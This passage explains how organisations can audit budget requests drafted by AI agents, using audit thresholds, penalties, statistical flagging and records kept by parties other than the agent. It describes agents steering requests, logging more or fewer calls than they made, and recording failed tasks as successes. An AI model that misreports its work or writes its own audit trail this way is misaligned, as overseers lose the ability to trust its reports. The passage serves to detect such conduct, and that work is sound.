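When the number of audits is at or below the threshold, everyone may report the highest need, and nobody can gain by being the only one to report truthfully. Suppose 1,000 departments each need either $14,400 or $21,600 a month, and the penalty for a false claim is $21,600. The threshold is then 333 audits.

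If headquarters can afford only 300 audits and every department claims the higher budget, each has a 30% chance of being audited. A false claim is then worth $15,120 on average, more than the $14,400 from an honest claim. But if only the 400 departments that need the higher budget claim it, 75% of those claims are audited, and a false claim is worth less on average than an honest one. The same 300 audits can therefore result in either honest claims or every department claiming the higher budget. Das and colleagues assume the outcome that is worst for the organisation, which is cautious but sensible when one agent product writes many departments' requests and could change them all at once.

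Running more audits than the threshold doesn't guarantee honesty. If some departments need $18,000, the threshold falls to 167, because the formula counts only the last step, from $18,000 to $21,600. Departments that need $14,400 have more to gain from lying, so they may still do it.

Raising the penalty reduces the number of audits needed. A $43,200 penalty would lower the original threshold from 333 to 167. But a penalty, like a charge for compute, works only if it matters to whoever makes the claim. Auditors also make mistakes. If they miss a fifth of false claims, the threshold rises from 333 to about 417. If they sometimes accuse honest departments, a harsh penalty may discourage reasonable requests.

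A statistical test can direct audits to the most suspicious requests. In the earlier example, 65 audits would cover every flagged request and catch 80% of all steered requests. This works only when steering is rare. If 600 of the 1,000 requests were steered, the test would flag 500, and 65 audits would catch only about one in ten of the steered requests.

### Records the agent can't write

All of these checks need records from before anyone was suspicious, and someone other than the agent should keep them.

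| Record | What it allows | Who or what could keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast and measure of success | Comparing plans and promises with results | Finance |
| Tokens and cost for each deployment | Checking claimed usage | Supplier's meter |
| Full list of tasks, including failures | Finding omissions | A ticket system the agent can't edit |
| Every draft of a request, with its writer | Estimating what the agent's text added | Document version history |
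| Rejected requests and reasons | Checking what the agent displaced | The committee |
| Agent's messages, searches, instructions and model version | Tracing how it influenced a decision | A separate logging program |

If the agent writes these records itself, most of the tests can miss the steering at the same time. Its results will match its promises, the second allocator will read the agent's own account under another name, and the digits in its figures may look ordinary. This can happen even if the agent is sincere, as with the support agent that overrated its drafts.

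A company can detect some steering by comparing an agent's records with those kept by someone else. If a support agent's log shows 40,000 replies at six calls each, and each call uses 20,000 tokens, the agent should have used 4.8 billion tokens. A supplier's bill for 7.2 billion would mean that the agent made nine calls per reply or that its log is incomplete. But the company can't tell from the bill whether the extra calls were necessary.

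To catch an agent that records failures as successes, staff have to examine some of its work. Suppose the agent did 40 tasks and recorded 10 failures as successes. If staff check five tasks at random, they have about a 78% chance of finding at least one false entry. Staff must choose the tasks themselves, from a list the agent can't remove tasks from.
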